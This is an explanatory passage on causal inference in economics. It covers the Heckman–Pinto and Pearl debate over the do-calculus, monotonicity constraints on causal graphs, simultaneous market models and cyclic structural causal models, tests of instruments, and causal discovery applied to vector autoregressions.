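A control function is an estimate of how selection changes the unobserved part of the outcome. Under the threshold rule, the graduates in a group with enrolment rate p are the people with ranks up to p. If the outcome equation is additive, with unobserved skills as a separate term, graduates' mean outcome is a constant plus some function of p. The analyst estimates this function and extends it to p = 1, where everybody has a degree and there is no selection. In Heckman's 1979 correction for sample selection, the best-known example, the function's shape comes from the normal distribution.

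The choice of shape can matter a lot. In the lottery data, 50% of graduates are well paid where enrolment is 20%, and 67% where it is 60%. A straight line through these two points reaches 83% at full enrolment. A similar line for people without degrees gives 44% at zero enrolment, so the average treatment effect would be about 0.40. But under the bounds we have already seen, at most 80% of the population could be well paid if everybody had a degree. Those bounds don't depend on the straight line, so the analyst could tell that the line must be wrong.

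Economists also restrict how the unobserved terms in different equations are related. Suppose a researcher has two test scores for each person, and each score is the person's ability plus an error. If the errors are unrelated to ability and to each other, the covariance of the scores equals the variance of ability. If each score has a variance of 100 and their covariance is 60, 60% of the variation in each score comes from ability and the rest comes from error. The researcher can use this share to correct for the error when controlling for ability.

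In a 2020 paper that Heckman and Pinto summarize, Pinto and three co-authors use a restriction of this kind to study mediation. Suppose a grant affects whether people get a degree, and a degree affects pay partly by helping them get professional jobs. The grant can serve as an instrument for the degree but not, in general, for the job. Pinto and his co-authors assume that one set of unobserved factors affects degrees and jobs, that another affects jobs and pay, and that the two sets are independent. The grant and the first set both affect the degree, which makes it a collider, so among people with degrees the grant is related to the first set and, through it, to jobs. The grant remains unrelated to the second set, so it is an instrument for the job among people with the same education.

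A causal graph can show part of each restriction. The independence of two errors appears as a missing arc between them. The graph can't show that ability and error add up to the test score, or that the grant never discourages anyone.

### Is this a limitation of the do-calculus?

The do-calculus applies only to nonparametric models that a DAG fully describes, which Heckman and Pinto call "a major limitation". They object that this excludes most of the popular tools of empirical economics, including separability, additivity, monotonicity and restrictions across equations.

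Pearl answers that a method is limited only if it fails at its own task, and that nobody calls multiplication limited because it can't add. He compares nonparametric identification to the Greek geometers' attempts to construct figures with only a straightedge and compass, a deliberate restriction that didn't prevent anyone from building other tools. He also argues that economists can't know whether they need an assumption about the form of the equations until they try to do without one. Because the do-calculus is complete, its failure to identify an effect gives them "the license to give up" and look for such assumptions.

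Both sides are right about the calculus on the lottery data. It correctly classifies the average effect as unidentified, because some models that fit the data have an effect of −0.10 and others 0.50. Heckman and Pinto get a more definite answer only by adding assumptions. Pearl's claim that the calculus is complete holds for the standard identification problem, but *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* (2026) proves that it fails for a more general one.

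The real disagreement is about the SCM framework as a whole. Pearl says that its logic of counterfactuals can use monotonicity, linearity and similar assumptions systematically. This is true in principle, because monotonicity is a restriction on g, requiring that g(1, v, u) be at least as large as g(0, v, u) for every v and u. Balke and Pearl had also worked with response types much like those of Imbens and Angrist. But when Pearl replied to Heckman and Pinto in 2013, computer scientists had results only for particular cases, and no general method for determining what follows when monotonicity is added to an arbitrary graph.

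Imbens thinks this gap reflects a weakness of graphs. He argues that they don't naturally show monotonicity, and that he and Angrist found their result because they were working with potential outcomes. The definition of a complier requires both T(0) and T(1). He also quotes Pearl and Mackenzie's concession in *The Book of Why* that instrumental variables uncover information that "goes beyond the do-calculus".

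Pearl's defence is of little practical use to economists working with the simple instrumental-variable graph. They already know they need another assumption, and the calculus can't help them choose between monotonicity and a constant effect. That choice depends on what they know about how people respond to grants. His argument matters much more for larger models, where few people could guess whether a restriction is necessary.

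### Adding monotonicity to graphs

Imbens quotes Hünermund's 2019 prediction that computer scientists would soon work on shape restrictions such as monotonicity. Maiti, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025) did so in *Counterfactual Identification Under Monotonicity Constraints*. They put a plus sign on an arrow if raising the cause never lowers the effect, and a minus sign if it never raises the effect. Earlier researchers had also put signs on arrows, but mainly to derive inequalities. The sign of a path is the product of the signs on its arrows. If every path from one variable to another is positive, raising the first never lowers the second.

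For an effect with two values, the signs justify two new rules. In the lottery example, with a plus sign on the arrow from Z to T, the rules are:

- Simplification: anyone who would get a degree without the offer would also get one with it, so P(T(0) = 1, T(1) = 1) = P(T(0) = 1).
- Difference: the share of compliers is P(T(0) = 0, T(1) = 1) = P(T(1) = 1) − P(T(0) = 1), which is 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40.

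Both rules still hold when the analyst adds other potential outcomes, such as Y(1), to each probability, and Plecko and colleagues use this to derive the LATE. Maiti and colleagues combine the rules with earlier methods for counterfactuals in an algorithm called M-ID, which takes a graph with signs, along with observational and experimental data. Maiti and colleagues prove that any formula the algorithm returns is correct.

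Their main example is the effect of joining a 401(k), an American workplace pension plan, on total wealth. The economist Alberto Abadie had studied these plans using eligibility as the instrument and financial assets as the outcome. Maiti and colleagues suppose that eligibility and total wealth share an unobserved cause, such as occupation, which would make eligibility an invalid instrument for the effect on wealth. A taste for saving may also affect both joining and financial assets.

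The analyst can still find the effect on compliers, called the local average treatment effect (LATE), in two stages. Eligibility remains a valid instrument for the effect of joining on financial assets, and controlling for income and eligibility removes all confounding from the joint effect of joining and financial assets on total wealth. Combining these two effects gives the LATE. The usual formula gives the wrong answer here, even when it controls for financial assets.

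To check this, the researchers sorted income, assets and wealth in Abadie's data into quartiles, built an artificial model that matched the sorted data, and generated 30,000 observations from it. Their formula recovered the true effects in all four income groups, while the two alternatives did not. The test shows that the formula works if the graph is right, but not that the graph describes real savers. The formula would fail if people with a taste for saving also pay off their mortgages faster, as they may, because this would raise their total wealth without affecting their financial assets.

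Imbens has since co-authored *Challenges in Statistics* (Cinelli, Feller and colleagues, 2025), which says that monotonicity was hard to show on a graph "until recently" and that several proposals now exist, including the plus sign. By Vytlacil's theorem, a plus sign on the arrow from the instrument to the treatment expresses the same assumption as the economists' threshold rule. Heckman and Pinto are still right that no set of independence relations in an ordinary DAG can express this assumption.

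Computer scientists continued this work in 2026. *Bounds and Identification of Joint Probabilities of Potential Outcomes and Observed Variables* (Hashimoto, Kawakami and Tian, 2026) proposes new kinds of monotonicity for treatments and outcomes with several levels, and calculates the resulting bounds by linear programming. *Sharp bounds for posterior causal attribution given complete factual records* (2026) studies the probability that an exposure caused an outcome that has already happened. Without monotonicity, the graph and the data give only a range for this probability. If the exposure and everything it affects each have two values, and every equation involved is monotonic, the probability equals the lower end of the range.

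Maiti and colleagues place their method, M-ID, between two cases that researchers have studied much more thoroughly: models with no restrictions on the equations and models in which every equation is linear. The only restriction M-ID accepts is monotonicity, so an economist who wants to assume additive errors or a normal distribution still has to work out the consequences separately.

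## Can causal graphs describe markets, where variables determine each other?

In most of the examples so far, causation runs in one direction. A degree affects pay at thirty, but pay at thirty can't affect whether someone got a degree. But in a market, the price affects how much people buy, and how much they want to buy affects the price. Economists describe this with simultaneous models, in which two or more variables determine each other. The graph of such a model has a loop, so it isn't a DAG, and the standard do-calculus doesn't apply to it.

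### What a tax reveals about demand

Suppose that at price P, buyers want 100 − 2P units of a good each week and sellers offer 10 + P. The market clears when the two quantities are equal:

```
Demand:       Q = 100 − 2P
Supply:       Q = 10 + P
Equilibrium:  P = 30, Q = 40
```

The two equations are the model's structural form. Each describes what one side of the market would do at any price, but sales records contain only the points where the two lines cross. If both lines move from week to week, a regression of quantity on price generally doesn't give the slope of either line.

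Now the government charges sellers a tax of 6 per unit. Sellers who charge P keep P − 6, so they offer 10 + (P − 6) = 4 + P. The price rises to 32 and sales fall to 36. The tax moved the supply line, so the equilibrium moved along the demand line. Dividing the change in quantity by the change in price therefore gives the slope of demand, −4/2 = −2.

The same calculation works for taxes of any size. Write τ for the tax, and let D be the number of extra units that buyers want at every price, for instance because their incomes have risen:

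```
Structural form            Reduced form
Q = 100 − 2P + D           P = 30 + D/3 + τ/3
Q = 10 + P − τ             Q = 40 + D/3 − 2τ/3
```

The reduced form gives price and quantity in terms of outside influences alone. Ordinary least squares can estimate it if those outside influences are unrelated to the unobserved influences on the market. The slope of demand is the ratio of the two tax coefficients, −2/3 to 1/3, or −2, and the slope of supply is the ratio of the two coefficients on D, 1/3 to 1/3, or 1. Economists call this method indirect least squares. When each equation has one outside influence, it gives the same answer as the 1928 formula for instrumental variables, with the tax as an instrument for the price.

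The method depends on an exclusion restriction, which means that the tax doesn't appear in the demand equation. At a given shelf price, buyers presumably don't care how much of their money goes to the government. But suppose the good is a sugary drink, and publicity about the tax makes people want 3 fewer units at every price. The price then rises only to 31 and sales fall to 35. The ratio is −5, and an analyst who trusted it would greatly overestimate how sensitive buyers are to price.

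Heckman and Pinto show that the method doesn't require straight lines. For two equations Y₁ = g₁(Y₂, X₁, U₁) and Y₂ = g₂(Y₁, X₂, U₂), in which X₂ affects Y₁ only through Y₂,

```
∂g₁/∂Y₂ = (∂Y₁/∂X₂) / (∂Y₂/∂X₂)
```

The right-hand side comes from the reduced form, which exists only if the equations have a solution. Econometricians call this requirement completeness, but it is unrelated to the completeness of the do-calculus.

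Heckman and Pinto also combine the two forms to separate direct from indirect effects. For example, if higher incomes make buyers want 6 more units at every price, the price rises by 2, and the higher price makes them want 4 fewer, so sales rise by only 2.

### A price set by decree

Suppose the government drops the tax and orders that the price be 20. Buyers want 60 units and sellers offer 30. The three statements Q = 100 − 2P, Q = 10 + P and P = 20 can't all be true, so the analyst has to give something up. It helps to write the quantity that buyers want and the quantity that sellers offer as separate variables, with market clearing as a third equation that makes them equal:

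| Equation that P = 20 replaces | Result | A policy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | Buyers get 60 | The government makes up any shortfall from its own stocks |
| Demand | Buyers get 30 | The government issues ration coupons for whatever sellers offer |
| Market clearing | Buyers want 60, sellers offer 30 | The government caps the price and does nothing else |

In the schooling example do(T = 1) had only one meaning because schooling had its own equation, but price has none here. The demand equation gives the quantity wanted, the supply equation gives the quantity offered, and the market-clearing condition sets the two equal without containing the price. Richardson and Robins observe that the model includes potential outcomes for both quantities at each price, but none for the price itself. The model therefore falls outside the usual form of Pearl's framework, which requires one equation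 for each endogenous variable. Market clearing isn't an ordinary causal arrow either, because neither quantity produces the other.

An analyst can get an SCM by rewriting one of the equations with price on the left. Supply becomes P = Q − 10, and the graph is a loop, Q ⇄ P. But the analyst could just as well rewrite demand as P = 50 − Q/2. Both versions have the same equilibrium, yet do(P = 20) gives Q = 60 in the first and Q = 30 in the second. The economist Stephen LeRoy maintains that economists use the equality sign in its usual mathematical sense, so which variable is on the left has no causal meaning. On that view, neither version is right, and structural equations don't describe potential outcomes for price or quantity.

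A better solution is to name the equation along with the variable. *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* (Mooij, 2026) uses graphs with one kind of node for variables and another for equations, and writes do(f: X = x) for an intervention that replaces equation f with X = x. In this notation, the three rows of the table are do(supply: P = 20), do(demand: P = 20) and do(clearing: P = 20).

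The same ambiguity arises outside economics. Mooij's example is a bathtub with the tap running. In equilibrium, outflow equals inflow, outflow depends on the pressure at the drain, and pressure depends on the depth of the water. Somebody could hold the depth at a chosen level by adding or removing water with a bucket, which replaces the first equation and changes the outflow. They could also hold it there by adjusting the size of the drain, which replaces the second equation and leaves outflow equal to inflow.

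### Pearl's coffee market

Pearl worked through a price control himself, in a paper with Alexander Balke, *Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models* (2013, dating from 1995). They start from a textbook model in which demand determines quantity and supply determines price. With their numbers, and with all other influences at their averages, the coffee market is

```
q = 19 − 1.8p      (households)
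p = 0.5q           (producers)
```

The price is therefore $5, and households want 10 units. If the government sets the price at $7, Balke and Pearl replace the second equation with p = 7, and demand falls to 19 − 12.6 = 6.4. If the market itself produces a price of $7, expected demand is higher, at 9.66, because a high price is often a sign that people want a lot of coffee.

Balke and Pearl then add tea, which people buy more of when coffee is expensive. Suppose households currently want only 4 units of tea, half the usual amount. Coffee is then probably cheap, at about $4.20. But even at that price, expected demand for coffee is only 10.13 units, barely above average, so the taste for coffee must be weaker than usual. At a price of $7, households would want 5.13 units of coffee.

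The loop does not prevent these calculations, because setting the price removes one of the two equations and leaves a recursive model. However, the results show only how much households want to buy. At $7 they can probably buy that amount, because producers would be willing to sell 14 units. At $4 households would want 11.8 units but producers would offer only 8. A model without the supply equation gives 11.8 and does not show the shortage.

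### Does fixing do better?

Heckman and Pinto object to this treatment, arguing that methods built on DAGs need special adjustments for simultaneous models, while fixing extends to them easily. They also think that "shutting one equation down" while everything else stays the same often "strains credibility". If two friends influence each other's smoking, for example, the analyst has to imagine that the first affects the second but not the reverse. The problem is common, since markets, games between competing firms and social interactions all have this structure.

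Their alternative keeps both equations and puts a hypothetical price into each one separately. At a price of 20, demand is 60 and supply is 30. They estimate these responses with exclusion restrictions, as in the tax example, without shutting down either equation.

The first objection is weaker than it looks, because fixing the price in the demand equation is the same calculation as Balke and Pearl's. Replacing the price with a hypothetical copy in that equation cuts the loop just as deleting the supply equation does, and both operations give a demand slope of −2. Fixing doesn't predict the effects of a decree either, since 60 and 30 are plans that can't both come true. To predict sales, an analyst has to add an assumption about what happens when plans conflict, such as that nobody can force sellers to sell.

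Heckman and Pinto are right that the tax method estimates the slope without anybody controlling the price, even hypothetically. They are also right that the do-calculus, as Pearl published it, covers only recursive models. Pearl replies that the wider SCM framework extends naturally to simultaneous causation.

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern had already given this reply a formal basis. In 2000, as Hünermund and Bareinboim note, he showed that the axioms for counterfactuals in an SCM also hold in nonrecursive models. The simplest case is a model whose equations have exactly one solution before and after any intervention. The market with the tax illustrates one of the axioms, reversibility. If setting the price at 32 would make buyers want 36 units, and setting the quantity at 36 would make sellers ask for 32, then the market reaches that price and quantity when nobody sets either.

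### What goes wrong with loops

Halpern's simplest case excludes many models. *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (Bongers, Peters and colleagues, 2016) shows that equations with loops may have no solution or several, and that an intervention can turn a model with one solution into one with none.

When variables determine each other, an intervention can leave a model with no solution or with more than one. Suppose three friends are deciding whether to go to a party. Ann goes exactly when Ben goes, and Cara goes exactly when Ann goes. Ben does what Ann does if Cara stays at home, and the opposite if Cara goes. These rules are consistent only if nobody goes. If somebody drags Cara to the party, Ann still goes exactly when Ben does, but Ben goes exactly when Ann doesn't, so no outcome satisfies both rules. If somebody instead keeps Cara at home, there are two solutions,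 because Ann and Ben can both go or both stay at home. Without a further rule for choosing between these solutions, the model doesn't determine the effect of keeping Cara at home.

Economists know this problem from models of discrete choices, where completeness often fails. Heckman and Pinto say that analysts can still draw conclusions about the set of possible outcomes.

Loops also affect the link between the graph and the data. In a DAG with independent background variables, once we know the values of a variable's parents, its other non-descendants give no further information about it. This is the local Markov condition, and Heckman and Pinto point out that it breaks down in simultaneous models. Consider a market in which income shifts demand and wages shift supply:

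```
  Income → Q ⇄ P ← Wages
```

Suppose income and wages are unrelated overall. By the rules of d-separation, they should also be unrelated among weeks with the same price and quantity, because every path between them contains a chain whose middle variable we hold constant. This is correct in a linear market, but it generally fails if income also changes how strongly buyers respond to the price, and wages change how strongly sellers respond. The probability of a particular price and quantity then depends partly on the sum of the two responses, so learning about one response changes what we should believe about the other.

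### Rules that survive

Some of these properties still hold if the loops are weak enough. *Constraint-Based Causal Discovery using Partial Ancestral Graphs in the presence of Cycles* (2020) describes a class of "simple" SCMs, which includes every recursive SCM and some models with loops, such as the model of the coffee market but not that of the party. A simple SCM implies exactly one distribution for the data, and it remains simple after any intervention that sets variables to constants.

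Simple SCMs obey a more conservative version of d-separation, called σ-separation. Under σ-separation, holding the middle variable of a chain or fork constant blocks a path only if the path follows an arrow from that variable out of its loop. In the graph above, the path from income to wages goes from Q to P, which is in the same loop, so holding Q constant doesn't block it. σ-separation therefore avoids the mistake, because it doesn't imply that income and wages are unrelated.

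Bongers and colleagues also show when an analyst can leave variables out of a model with loops. If the omitted part has exactly one output for each input, the analyst can replace it with that input-output relationship without changing the results of interventions or counterfactuals for the remaining variables.

Mooij's graphs of variables and equations cover more cases, including markets where price has no equation of its own. His separation rule for these graphs treats all the variables in a loop as a unit and accounts for variables that others completely determine. From it he derives a do-calculus that goes beyond Pearl's three rules. Heckman and Pinto's complaint that graphical methods can't handle simultaneity was fair of the do-calculus they discussed, but it no longer holds for graphical methods in general.

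### Wold's causal chains

The Swedish statistician Herman Wold thought models of markets shouldn't contain loops. In the 1940s and 1950s he argued with Haavelmo and the Cowles Commission over whether economists should study demand with recursive models, which he called causal chains, or with simultaneous equations. The choice affected whether economists could rely on least squares to estimate demand. Haavelmo had shown that least squares is biased in simultaneous models, but Wold and Ragnar Bentzel showed in 1946 that it is appropriate in recursive ones.

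Wold and Robert Strotz later used the example of a crop market, which Hünermund and Bareinboim retell. Farmers decide how much to grow according to last year's price, and this year's price then depends on the harvest. With the numbers from the tax example,

```
Harvest:  Qₜ = 4 + Pₜ₋₁
Price:    Pₜ = 50 − Qₜ/2
```

If the price was 30 before the tax, the first harvest after the tax is 34 and the price rises to 33. The next harvest is 37 and the price falls to 31.50, then rises to 32.25 before settling at 32. This process contains no causal loop. A loop appears only when an economist assumes that this year's price equals last year's. That assumption doesn't describe anyone's behaviour and may not be true of the data.

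Strotz and Wold concluded, as Bentzel and Bent Hansen had in 1954, that a single equation in a simultaneous model doesn't describe a stimulus and a response. They regarded such models as shortcuts for an underlying dynamic process. Bentzel and Hansen also argued that loops can come from the data. If people react to each other within days but statisticians publish only annual totals, a recursive process will look simultaneous.

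Haavelmo himself criticized the standard market model in 1958 because it doesn't explain how the price reaches equilibrium. Richardson and Robins explain this by adding merchants, who raise the price when buyers want more than sellers offer and lower it when they want less. In a simplified version, merchants change the price by 0.2 for each unit of difference. When the government introduces the tax at a price of 30, buyers want 40 units and sellers offer 34, so the price rises by 1.2 to 31.2. It then rises to 31.68 and 31.87, approaching 32. The price reaches equilibrium only if merchants don't overreact. If they changed it by 1 for each unit, it would go from 30 to 36, then to 24, then to 48, and the swings would keep growing.

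The crop market and the merchants' market have the same equilibrium, but in a recursive model price has its own equation, so do(P = 20) has a definite meaning. Without the tax, setting the crop's price to 20 replaces the buyers' equation, and the next harvest is 30. In the merchants' market, it replaces the merchants' rule and causes a shortage, with buyers wanting 60 units and sellers offering 30. The equilibrium equations alone don't determine which answer is right, because they don't specify who sets the price or when.

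According to Ambuehl and colleagues, the standard way to fit feedback into a DAG is to unfold the loop over time. This makes the model dynamic, which is inconvenient for economists who want to study a static equilibrium. Alternatively, they say, the loop can be replaced with its reduced form, which in the market leaves arrows from the tax and incomes to price and quantity. We can use this graph to predict the effect of another tax, but not how much buyers would want at a price of 20, because it no longer contains a demand equation.

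### Demand and supply as nodes

A recent proposal keeps both the equilibrium and the DAG. Hirth, Peters and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Elasticities in Autocorrelated Time Series Using Causal Mechanism Graphs*, add nodes that stand for whole functions, an idea that Imbens had sketched in his criticism of graphs. The demand function and the supply function together determine the price that clears the market, and the price and the demand function then determine how much people buy:

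```
  Demand function  →  Price  ←  Supply function  ←  Wind
          ↘             ↙
            Quantity
```

The demand function affects both price and quantity, so it is an ordinary confounder, which makes simultaneity a form of confounding. The graph also distinguishes a tax, which changes the supply function, from setting the price, which deletes the two arrows into price. When the price is set, the graph shows how much people would be willing to consume at that price, which is how Hirth and colleagues define their target.

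They apply the method to hourly electricity demand in Germany, using wind power as an instrument for price. Wind shifts supply, but windy hours tend to follow windy hours, so wind now is related to the previous hour's price, which affected that hour's demand. If factories and households can't adjust at once, that earlier demand affects demand now, and wind is linked to demand by a route other than the current price. In their simplest model, the graph shows that controlling for the previous hour's demand blocks this route.

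In the German data, the estimates that are valid under the widest range of the paper's models show demand falling by about 200 megawatts when the price rises by one euro per megawatt-hour. An estimate that ignores the timing is half as large. In the simulation of the simplest model, ignoring the timing makes the response look too large, so the direction of the error depends on how demand adjusts.

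Hirth and colleagues also suggest why graphs disappeared from econometrics. Tinbergen and Wold had both drawn diagrams with arrows, but economists associated these with the view that the economy is recursive. Most economists preferred to think of it as in equilibrium, so they rejected the diagrams along with that view.

### Changing one equation at a time

Everyone in this debate relies on autonomy in some form, meaning that one equation stays the same when another changes. Philosophers call this modularity, and Nancy Cartwright has argued in *Hunting Causes and Using Them* (2007) and elsewhere that it often fails. One of her examples is a carburettor, the part of an older car engine that mixes fuel with air. The shape of its chamber affects several causal relations at once, because engineers save space and material by making one part do several jobs. Reshaping the chamber to change one of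 these relations therefore changes the others too. She also sees no reason to assume that each relation in an economy has its own mechanism.

LeRoy goes further. In a passage that Richardson and Robins quote, he writes that the assumption "is virtually never satisfied in economic models", since each outside influence typically affects several variables in equilibrium. This reason isn't convincing, because an influence can affect every variable in a market through a single equation. The tax changed both price and quantity, but it entered only the supply equation, and buyers responded to price as they had before.

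Cartwright's argument is harder to answer because it concerns the equations themselves. If the same shops both buy and sell a good, a shock to their finances may change both demand and supply. In that case, no policy that works through those finances can shift one curve without the other. Whether this happens depends on the market and the policy, so an analyst has to defend autonomy case by case.

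Heckman and Pinto also rely on a form of autonomy when they use a tax to find the slope of demand, because they assume that the demand equation stays the same while supply shifts. But the assumption is easier to believe for a small tax than for a decree that replaces an equation. A tax of 6 moves the price from 30 to 32, and buyers may hardly notice. If the government caps the price at 20, buyers who expect empty shelves may start to hoard, and they would then want more than 60 at that price.

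## Where do the assumptions come from, and can data refute them?

Autonomy is only one of the assumptions that a causal model needs. The analyst also has to decide which variables affect which, and often what form the equations take.

The assumptions in a graph are its missing arrows, which rule out direct effects, and its missing two-headed arcs, which rule out unobserved common causes. Pearl describes both kinds as qualitative. For example, someone who knows how employers set pay can be confident that employers ignore tuition fees without knowing how much a degree raises pay.

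Economists take many of their assumptions from theories about what people want and what they can afford. Suppose a household buys the basket of goods it likes best among those it can afford. If its income and all prices double, it can afford the same baskets as before, so it should buy the same one. The budget constraint also means that if an extra $100 of income raises spending on food by $30, it must raise other spending and saving by $70. If the economist also assumes equilibrium, the quantity households demand must equal the quantity firms supply. A graph with arrows from prices and income to purchases would show none of these restrictions.

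Theory can also justify leaving an arrow out of a causal graph. For example, a tax on sellers changes what households can afford only through the shelf price, so the graph has no direct arrow from the tax to demand.

### What missing arrows imply

A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables fits any data, so no observations could refute it. A missing arrow makes the graph testable if the two variables it would have connected share no unobserved causes with each other or with the rest of the graph. The two variables must then be independent given some set of the other variables, which can be checked against the data.

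Suppose an economist thinks that a firm's research spending affects its workforce size only by raising sales. Research spending and workforce size should then be unrelated among firms with the same sales. If the equations are linear, and sales correlate at 0.6 with research spending and 0.5 with workforce size, the correlation between research spending and workforce size must be 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. A correlation of 0.50 in a large sample would refute the economist's causal graph.

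A correlation of 0.30 wouldn't confirm it, because two other graphs imply the same number:

| Graph | Correlation between research and workforce | Would a research subsidy change the workforce? |
|---|---|---|
| Research → sales → workforce | 0.30 | Yes |
| Research ← sales ← workforce | 0.30 | No |
| Research ← sales → workforce | 0.30 | No |
| Research → sales ← workforce | 0 | No |

The first three graphs imply the same independence, so even unlimited data on these variables couldn't show which is right unless the analyst assumed more about the equations. The collider in the last row implies a different independence. Thomas Verma and Pearl proved in 1990 that any two DAGs imply the same independences exactly when they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes have no arrow between them.

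Pearl concedes that data can test only a tiny part of the assumptions in a typical model. He adds that a model with no testable implications can still be useful, because it shows what follows for anyone who accepts its assumptions.

### Testing an instrument

The standard graph for an instrument implies no independence among the instrument Z, the treatment T and the outcome Y, because an unobserved confounder affects both T and Y. Many economists thought that nobody could check such a model against data, and Imbens and Angrist wrote in 1994 that it was untestable even when researchers randomize Z. Pearl showed a year later that data can sometimes refute it. If all three variables have two values, a valid instrument must satisfy four inequalities, one of which is

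```
P(Y = 1, T = 1 | Z = 1) + P(Y = 0, T = 1 | Z = 0) ≤ 1
```

Suppose a second city offers college grants by lottery. Of the winners, 70% get a degree and a well-paid job. Of the losers, 60% get a degree but no well-paid job. These shares add up to 1.3, which is more than 1, so the lottery can't be a valid instrument for the effect of a degree.

If it were valid, the winners would be a random sample of school leavers, so at least 70% of all school leavers would be well paid with a degree. The losers would also be a random sample, so at least 60% would not be well paid with a degree. Nobody can be in both categories, so the two shares cannot add up to more than 100%, but here they add up to at least 130%.

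Pearl's general condition, for variables with any finite number of values, is that for every treatment t

```
Σ_y max_z P(y, t | z) ≤ 1
```

For each outcome, we find the instrument value at which the largest share of units has both that outcome and t, and then add up these shares.

If the lottery was random, a violation means that winning affected pay other than through a degree, for instance because winners also got a mentor. In a drug trial where a placebo rules out such direct effects, a violation would mean that the randomization went wrong.

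The test detects only severe problems, because the inequality fails only if Z produces large changes in Y among people whose treatment stays the same. In the first city's lottery, the largest of the four sums is 0.60, far below the limit. But the same data would fit a population in which degrees make no difference to anyone's pay and winning the lottery itself raises the share of well-paid people by 10 percentage points.

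Monotonicity makes the test stricter. If the grant never discourages anyone from getting a degree, it can't reduce the share of people who are graduates with well-paid jobs or the share who are graduates without them. If graduates without well-paid jobs made up 5% of winners and 10% of losers, the data would fail this stricter test but pass the original one. However, the failure could mean that the grant discouraged some people, not that the lottery was a bad instrument.

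The inequality cannot refute an instrument if all three variables follow a normal distribution, because as long as Z and T are correlated, some linear model with Z as a valid instrument will fit the data perfectly. Pearl conjectured that no data can refute an instrument when the treatment is continuous, and Huy Cao proved this for instruments with a countable number of values.

### Comparing two instruments

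Economists more often test instruments against each other. One instrument gives only one estimate of a linear effect, so there is nothing to compare it with. A model with two instruments for the same treatment is overidentified, meaning it has more restrictions than the analyst needs to calculate the effect. If both instruments are valid and the effect is the same for everyone, the two estimates should differ only by chance. Economists usually use the Sargan–Hansen test to check whether the difference is larger than chance would explain.

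Two bad instruments can pass this test. Suppose a degree raises everybody's chance of a well-paid job by 10 percentage points. A grant raises the share of graduates by 40 points and also raises the share of well-paid people directly by 6 points. Living near a college raises the share of graduates by 20 points and the share of well-paid people directly by 3 points. The two estimates are

```
Grant:             (0.40 × 0.10 + 0.06) / 0.40 = 0.25
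Nearby college:    (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.03) / 0.20 = 0.25
```

They agree perfectly, and both are far too high.

Two good instruments can also fail a test that compares their estimates, because each estimate applies only to the people whose choices that instrument changes, and a degree may help one group more than the other. The instrumental inequality avoids this problem because it doesn't assume a constant effect, and it needs only one instrument.

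When a model fails a test of overidentifying restrictions, the test doesn't show which restriction is wrong. Pearl objects to testing whole models because the fault may lie in a part that has nothing to do with the question. He prefers to test a model's implications one at a time, for example by checking whether a particular regression coefficient is zero, as the model implies.

### Learning the graph from data

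An analyst can also search for the graphs that fit the data, which researchers call causal discovery. The best-known method, the PC algorithm, works in four steps:

1. Draw a line between every pair of variables.
2. Remove the line between two variables if they are independent, either overall or given some set of other variables.
3. If A and C each have a line to B but not to each other, and holding B constant makes them dependent, B is a collider. Point both lines at B.
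4. Orient any remaining line if the opposite direction would create a loop or a collider that step 3 should have found.

The remaining lines could point either way. The algorithm assumes that the true graph has no loops and that the analyst has measured all the common causes.

It also requires faithfulness, the assumption that variables are independent only where the graph implies it. Suppose cautious households spend less, which lowers national income, and the government always raises spending by just enough to cancel the fall. Caution and income are then uncorrelated, so step 2 removes the line between them, even though caution affects income. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler, 2026) proposes that researchers rely on experiments before tests of independence, and shows that experiments can reveal the graph under a weaker assumption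 that allows for such cancellations.

Exact cancellation is a coincidence unless someone intends it. *Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control* (2026) points out that the parameter values that violate faithfulness have measure zero, so a random draw would practically never produce them. But near-violations can be common, and in a limited sample a very weak correlation is hard to distinguish from none. The argument that cancellation would be a coincidence is also less convincing in economics, because governments and central banks try to produce this kind of cancellation.

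Exact relations between variables can violate faithfulness too. *Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks* (Gorbach, de Luna and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one variable is the sum of two independent quantities and another is their difference. If both quantities are normally distributed with equal variance, the sum and the difference are independent, even though they share both causes. Economic data contain many exact relations, such as profit equalling revenue minus costs.

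Pearl acknowledges that observational data can't test faithfulness. He considers it milder than the usual assumptions of structural models, because it doesn't require knowledge of the particular problem. But this also means that facts about a particular market can do little to support it.

### Money and the Federal Reserve

Macroeconomists became interested in search algorithms because they had no good way to decide what causes what within a month or a quarter. Many of them use vector autoregressions, which predict each variable from the past values of all the variables. The prediction errors are usually correlated, and to interpret them economists need a structural model that includes effects within the same period. They traditionally order the variables and assume that, within a period, each one affects only those later in the order.

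Eleven variables can be put in almost 40 million orders. Hoover, Demiralp and Perez (2008), in *Empirical Identification of the Vector Autoregression*, argue that theory rarely settles which order to use and that economists often fall back on "just so" stories, such as the claim that financial markets adjust faster than goods markets. The choice of order can change the results. Demiralp, Hoover and Perez (2006), in *A Bootstrap Method for Identifying and Evaluating a Structural Vector Autoregression*, compared several orders for US consumption, investment, output and money. After an unexpected rise in consumption, money balances rose under the order a search algorithm selected but fell under a conventional one.

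In *Searching for the Causal Structure of a Vector Autoregression* (2003), Demiralp and Hoover tested the PC algorithm on simulated data. When the effects were strong enough relative to the noise, the algorithm was very good at finding which variables were directly linked and moderately good at finding the direction of those links.

Hoover and colleagues then used it to study M2, a measure of the US money supply that includes cash, bank deposits and retail money-market funds. Federal Reserve staff assumed in their analysis that M2 grows in line with national income, apart from special factors such as mortgage refinancing. The researchers collected eleven monthly series for February 1990 to March 2005, including liquid deposits (the most active part of M2), industrial production, inflation, share prices and several interest rates.

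The algorithm linked 10 of the 55 pairs of variables. To see how stable the links were, the researchers repeated the search on 10,000 artificial datasets built by resampling the prediction errors. Six of the links appeared in more than 95% of these datasets, but one appeared in only 28%. A test of the overidentifying restrictions, which here are the missing arrows, rejected the graph with a p-value of 0.002. If those arrows were really absent, a fit this poor would occur in only 0.2% of samples. The researchers then added links that had appeared in at least 12% of the artificial datasets, removed the weakest one by one, and ended with a graph with a p-value of 0.102.

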